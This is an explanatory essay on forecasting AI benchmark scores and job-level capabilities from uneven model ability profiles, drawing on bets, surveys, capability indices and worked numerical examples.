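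One milestone was a score above 90% on MATH "using a no-calculator rule", defined as a ban on calculators and on programs that run scripts. Code Interpreter's 84.3% would not have counted even if it had been above 90%, because Code Interpreter runs scripts. The other milestones included a score above 80% on every MMLU subject, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could reliably unload a dishwasher.

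Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 at even odds on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. After Minerva, Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett conceded because he expected to lose, though he didn't think he had lost yet, so the end of the bet doesn't show that any model had passed 90% on MATH without a calculator.

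Barnett attributed his mistake to relying on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult. He downloaded the problems only after Minerva's result, and then estimated that about 80% of them were routine exercises.

The structure of the bet also worked against the two men. If each of the seven milestones had only a 25% chance of happening in time, and they were independent, the chance of at most one happening would be 0.75⁷ + 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶, or about 44%, so an even bet would lose on average. Progress on one milestone actually makes progress on others more likely, which raises the chance of at most one happening, but probably not enough to make the bet attractive.

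### The forecasts for 2025

Newer forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and AI Digest reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Use of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Part of the task |
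| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | Part of the task |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Part of the task |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Part of the task |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | Python allowed in Epoch AI's own tests |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the quality of the code the model starts with and 1 is the level of human experts.

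The largest miss was 20 points, compared with 38 for MATH in 2022. One likely reason for the smaller miss is that the forecasters didn't have to guess whether anyone would try tools. Four of the benchmarks test work on a computer, which a model can hardly do without tools, and Epoch AI always provides Python when it runs FrontierMath. Developers were also publishing new scores much more often than in 2021, so the record scores were closer to what models could do.

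The forecasters were not a typical group, since most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. However, people who expected this by 2030 forecast these benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later.

Forecasters still have to predict what developers will publish. Their forecasts were least accurate for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Many respondents expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on it because these might attract scrutiny, which seems to be one reason the forecasts were too low.

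The forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly because of lucky timing. OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and the organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened. Forecasters who answered early may have extrapolated from a much lower score.

### A procedure for forecasting one test

In the invented example below, the best model scores 60% on a test when it writes out its working, and a forecaster wants to predict the record a year from now.

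1. **Fix the rules in the question.** State whether a model may use a calculator, a code interpreter or search, since these can have very different effects. Also state how many answers it may write before submitting one, what training data it may use and who has to report the score.

2. **Forecast each condition separately.** Start with the condition that has the most past results, which is usually written working without tools. Suppose that past progress and a list of likely improvements both suggest 70%.

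3. **Estimate the recoverable errors.** Collect 100 wrong answers and mark the first calculation mistake in each. Correct it, then let the model continue from that point. Suppose 30 answers contain such a mistake, but only 12 end up right after the correction. A calculator would then recover about 12% of the errors. If the model still gets 30% of the questions wrong next year, this adds 3.6 points, not the 9 that the share of calculation mistakes suggests. With only 100 answers, anything from about 2 to 5 points is plausible. This method won't work for a code interpreter, which can replace the model's reasoning as well as its arithmetic. It is better to give a current model an interpreter and run it on a sample of the questions. Suppose this suggests a score of 82% next year.

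4. **Estimate the chance that someone will try the tool and publish the score in time.** If the question allows an interpreter and this chance is 50%, the record will probably be near 70% or near 82%. The average, 76%, is a poor summary because neither case makes it likely. The forecast should show both peaks.

5. **Leave room for improvements that aren't on the list.** Steinhardt's list was fairly good, but he forgot that larger models are usually trained on more data as well. He also didn't consider that the next record might come from a model with less specialised training than Minerva, which OpenAI's model apparently had. A forecaster can allow for such surprises by giving some probability to scores well above the total of the listed gains, and some to no progress at all. In this example, that might mean a 10% chance of a score above 90% and a 10% chance that the record stays close to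 60%.

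## Forecasting wider abilities from an uneven profile

Forecasters who predicted the record score on MATH could look at earlier records on the same test. Someone deciding whether a model could do an accountant's job usually has no such history and must infer untested abilities from tested ones. The most natural way to do this works well for people but often fails for models.

### Why passing a harder test isn't enough

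A person who passes a calculus exam can almost certainly add fractions, because calculus uses them constantly. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) points out that employers similarly tend to focus on specialist skills when hiring, assuming that all candidates share the same basic abilities to perceive, reason and communicate. This assumption is unsafe for a model, which may have learned an advanced skill without the basic one.

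In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on solutions to a million random boards of the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 grid until they are in order. The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards. But on a board one move from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence didn't indicate that they were wrong.

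People find boards within 20 moves of the solution easy because they need few moves. The model failed on them because of its training data. Only about one random board in three million is that close to the solution, so the million training boards probably included none.

Chatbots are trained on plenty of easy text, so they are unlikely to fail in quite this way on ordinary school problems. But a near-perfect score on any test is evidence about questions similar to those on the test, and easier questions may not be similar.

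### Human difficulty as a guide

Human difficulty is still a useful guide to a model's accuracy within a single kind of task. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from 2020–2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting data. For each task they chose a measure of difficulty that matched people's expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, with a strong correlation in nearly every case.

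However, they found hardly any level of difficulty at which users could rely on the answers. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. Newer models more often gave a plausible wrong answer where older ones had given no usable answer.

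These error rates are out of date, since the study excluded models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning. But the idea of ordering tasks by human difficulty is still widely used. The evaluation group METR orders tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) shows that a model's ability in one domain can be a poor guide to its ability in another. Leading models had time horizons of an hour or more on many coding and reasoning tests, but only about two minutes on tests of operating a computer through its screen. A model could therefore easily complete a task that takes a person ten minutes in one domain, but usually fail at a task of that length in another. The gap may since have narrowed, because scores on OSWorld, a computer-use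 test, rose steeply during 2025.

Grade level is likewise a good guide to which of two mathematics problems is harder for a model, but not to whether a mathematics problem is harder than a medical one. How hard people find a problem is a reasonable guide to which of two accounting problems is harder for a model, but a poor guide to whether a model that can do accounting can also plan a delivery route.

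### Rating questions by the abilities they need

One way to compare different kinds of task is to rate each question by what it requires. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) defines 18 scales for this, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and attention to detail. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, from 0 to 5 or above, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people on a sample.

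A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on the school word problems in GSM8K, where a typical question has demands of only 2 and 1 on those scales. It scored 13.3% on the harder version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. Both tests are meant to measure mathematical reasoning, but the difference in their demands explains the large gap in scores.

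The researchers then trained a simple program to predict, for each of 15 models, which questions it would get right. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right receives a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Using the model's average score as the prediction for every question gives an AUROC of 0.5, because all questions get the same probability.

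The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* compares the full set of ratings with simpler ones. The researchers got the single difficulty rating in the table by asking GPT-4o how hard each question was, from 1 to 5.

| Information used for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
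| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| How unusual, long and guessable the question is | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| All the ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The full ratings predict best in every column, but their lead over a single difficulty rating shrinks from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on new benchmarks, which are the closest of the three to the problem a forecaster faces. The third row is also a reason for caution, because the form of a question predicts a good deal even without considering the abilities it needs.

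Strong reasoning models may be harder to predict. When DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o rated the questions, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.80 for GPT-4o but 0.67 for o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model and the strongest of the 15. One likely reason is that the collection has very few questions hard enough to show where such a model fails. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than o1, so they would need even harder questions.

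Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a general-audience summary of the work, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which was measured on familiar tasks and is not the share of correct predictions.

### The case for one general score

Some researchers think a single number can predict much of what a model will do. Their usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from a table of who got what right. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this version for an index of mathematical ability:

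P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model of ability 2 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 3. A computer adjusts all the values until the predicted chances fit the real results as closely as possible.

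The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and each model has one ability score. This lets Epoch AI compare models tested on different benchmarks, even though 60% on a hard benchmark may imply more ability than 90% on an easy one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scores 150.

An order reversal doesn't necessarily contradict this theory, because b measures difficulty for models, not people. If every model did worse on elementary mathematics than on college medicine, the theory would give elementary mathematics a higher b. The problem arises when models have different strengths. Gemma 7B was far better than phi-2 at multi-digit calculation but far worse at comparing fractions. A single ability score can't reproduce this, because the formula predicts that the model with the higher θ will do better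 on both skills, as long as stronger models generally do better on each.

The supplement by Zhou and colleagues cites one study that found a single general factor behind models' benchmark scores and another that found three. Zhou and colleagues object to item response theory because its estimates depend on which models and questions are in the sample, and because most versions can't predict results on a question that no model has tried.

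The study by Prunty and colleagues, published in August 2026, is some of the best evidence that models share the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. They tested six systems from Google and OpenAI on 19,535 questions, each rated for the abilities it demands, and estimated each system's level in eight broad abilities. These levels use the same scale as the demand ratings, so a difference of 1 is one level of demand.

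| Ability | Average level of the six systems | Accuracy on questions that need it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 5.59 | 59.0 |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2 |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8 |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8 |
| Episodic memory | 3.23 | 56.0 |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8 |
| Object permanence (tracking objects that are out of sight) | 0.29 | 45.8 |

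All six systems had similar profiles: they were strongest in knowledge, language and social cognition, and weakest in the last three abilities in the table. Levels varied far more between abilities than between systems.

The shape may come partly from the rating scales. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a level-2 demand on object permanence is as hard as a level-2 demand on language. If it is harder, every system will seem weak at object permanence. Accuracy, shown in the last column of the table, also varies much less than the estimated levels do, which is another reason for some caution. The estimates for the three weakest abilities were also the hardest to separate from those for other abilities. A shared shape can still help predict the next system's results on the same scales, but it is weaker evidence about how the abilities compare with one another.

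### The case that gaps are local

Others think the important failures are too local for a general score to reveal. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes this with an economic model. Tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answers at scattered points. Between two such points it has to interpolate. At a distance u from one and v from the other, its expected squared error is

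uv / (u + v)

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway across a gap. A gap of length 2 has a maximum error of 0.5, and a gap of length 8 has a maximum error of 2.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, users meet a model's weaknesses more often than one would expect from a simple count of its weak areas.

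In the full model, the known points are placed randomly, so gaps more than twice the average length make up 14% of gaps but contain 41% of tasks. Doubling the number of known points halves the average gap but leaves both percentages unchanged. A larger model makes smaller errors overall, but they are just as uneven relative to their average.

This is a theory, not a measurement, and it assumes that a model's knowledge is scattered at random, which may not be true. A benchmark overstates reliability in this way only if its questions represent short gaps as heavily as long ones. If the questions come from the same mix of tasks that users bring, the average score is right, but users still can't tell from it which tasks will fail.

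In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a broader division, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Software can verify a proof, for example, but it can't reliably determine whether a business strategy is wise.

Epoch AI's analysis of progress fits this view. On three of its four measures, including the ECI, progress was roughly two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among earlier ones. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can easily train models on the results. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which allows five attempts at writing code and no outside tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning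 models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

### Forecasting from a stable shape

The two views mostly concern different predictions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Forecasters can use a general score to predict roughly how many questions a new model will get right on a broad test, without being able to predict which ones. In Gans's model, nobody can see where the gaps are, yet the spread of their sizes is perfectly predictable. The division between verifiable and open-ended tasks is itself a pattern forecasters can use.

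When the shape of the profile is stable, a forecaster can estimate a system's level in one ability by adding the usual difference for that ability to the system's general level. In the data from Prunty and colleagues, the four systems other than the two Gemini 3 models were about 1.4 levels weaker in action planning than overall. The table uses this difference to predict the action planning levels of the two Gemini 3 models.

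| System | Average level | Predicted action planning | Measured action planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.38 | 2.0 | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.70 | 2.3 | 4.25 |

The prediction for Gemini 3 Flash is close, but the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro is nearly two levels too low, an error far larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. Assuming that the profile keeps its shape is therefore a good starting point until a developer improves one ability much faster than the rest. A forecaster should allow for more change in planning than in language or general knowledge, because agents need planning and many developers are working on it.

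The consistent order in which small models acquire skills during pretraining also supports this kind of forecast, but only for simple skills.

### The uneven profile of late 2026

By late 2026, AI could do some things that no person had managed. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released that month. The conjecture was a famous open problem about how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. If a person had done work of that quality, we would infer that they were also very good at ordinary research.

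Language models with similar scores on a general index can differ in how well they do real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index.

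The marking rule also matters a lot, since an average score of 82% came with no passes. A report that is mostly right may save an employee hours, even if it isn't ready to publish. The models did worst at judgement. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. On a more routine job, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached a contractor's level.

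Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, reached a similar view from using Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies, and that its remaining gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.

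In one test, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable researched 35 major works, wrote and designed a website, and had other agents check its facts. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless, and the second turned the course into a children's game. Fable also explained the rhythm and wording of poems without addressing what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't identified any of them on its own.

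Mollick also asked Fable to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and need only 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments for the first issue. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan, but he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business. He suspected that a few hours of human work a week would be enough to make a real attempt.

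These are one user's impressions and not a controlled test. But they agree with Epoch AI's finding that a model can do most of a job at an expert level and still fail at a step an experienced person would hardly think of as separate, such as noticing that the result is dull.

### How one weak step can spoil a job

Suppose a job has five steps. A model completes four of them correctly 95% of the time and the fifth only 30% of the time. If every step has to succeed, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing the job is

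0.95⁴ × 0.30 ≈ 24%

If a tool lifts the weak step to 95%, the chance becomes 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The table compares this with other improvements.

| Change | Average success per step | Success at the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 24% |
| The four strong steps become perfect | 86% | 30% |
| The weak step rises to 50% | 86% | 41% |
| A tool lifts the weak step to 95% | 95% | 77% |

Making the four strong steps perfect adds only six points, because the weak step still fails 70% of the time. The tool adds 53 points, though it raises the average score per step by only 13. A model can therefore become much more useful without being replaced, much as GPT-4's score on MATH rose when it could run code. A new model may score higher on many benchmarks but be hardly more useful for a particular job if it hasn't improved at the weak step.

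The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- **The steps are independent.** In practice, difficult cases may cause several steps to fail together. But whatever the connection between the steps, the chance of success must lie between 10% and 30% without the tool and between 75% and 95% with it. The tool therefore adds at least 45 points.
- **Nobody catches mistakes.** If someone can recognise a failure at the weak step and let the model try up to three times, success at that step rises to 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and success at the whole job to about 54%. This assumes each attempt is independent, which is too optimistic if the model keeps making the same mistake.
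- **The tool does no harm.** The model has to use it correctly, and its output has to suit the next step.
- **The list is complete.** Two forgotten steps with 80% success each would reduce the final 77% to about 50%.
- **A strength can't make up for a weakness.** This is reasonable when each step needs the previous one's output, but less so when one task draws on several abilities at once.

A forecast can depend heavily on how far a model's strength in one ability makes up for its weakness in another. Suppose a task requires two abilities, and a model is three levels above the demand on one and three levels below it on the other. Averaging the two differences gives zero, which corresponds to a 50% chance of success. Prunty and colleagues use a rule that gives more weight to the weaker ability, which puts the chance at 9%. They chose this rule because it recovered the abilities of simulated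 systems well, but they have not yet tested whether real tasks follow it.

Zhou and colleagues compared similar rules on real benchmark questions. A plain average of the chances for each ability gave an AUROC of 0.74, as did a geometric mean, which penalises weak abilities more. A rule between the two gave 0.76. These differences are too small to show whether strengths can compensate for weaknesses on single questions, so a forecaster who is unsure should calculate the result under both assumptions.

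### Forecasting a whole job

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model could write its monthly spending report. The figures below are invented.

1. **List the steps.** Include the ones people do without thinking. Here the model has to read the invoices, sort them by category, add up the totals, compare these with the budget, and choose the change that most needs a manager's attention.

2. **Test each step separately.** Give the model correct input every time, so that a mistake in sorting doesn't count against its addition. Test the easy steps too, because success at harder ones doesn't guarantee them. Even 60 trials without a failure only show that the failure rate is probably below 5%.

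3. **Ask which gaps a tool can fill.** The model often gets the totals wrong, and a code interpreter should fix that. Test the step again with the tool, since the model may send it the wrong numbers. No obvious tool can choose the most important change.

| Step | Without tools | With a code interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices | 96% | 96% |
| Sort them | 94% | 94% |
| Add up the totals | 60% | 99% |
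| Compare with the budget | 96% | 96% |
| Choose the most important change | 55% | 55% |
| **Whole report** | **29%** | **47%** |

4. **Widen the forecast for the remaining gaps.** If the 55% comes from 40 examples, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 39% to 71%, which puts the whole report between 33% and 61%. A forecast for next year's model should be wider still. Progress has been fastest where a program can check the answers, so sorting and comparison will probably improve. Judgement might not improve at all, or it might reach 90%, which alone would raise the whole report to 77%.

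5. **Consider giving the weak step to a person.** If a manager makes the final choice and gets it right 95% of the time, the success rate rises to 81% today, without waiting for a better model.

6. **Try the whole job.** With the code interpreter, the model should produce about 9 good reports in 20. If it produces only 3, the list has probably left out a step, or the steps work worse together than they did apart.
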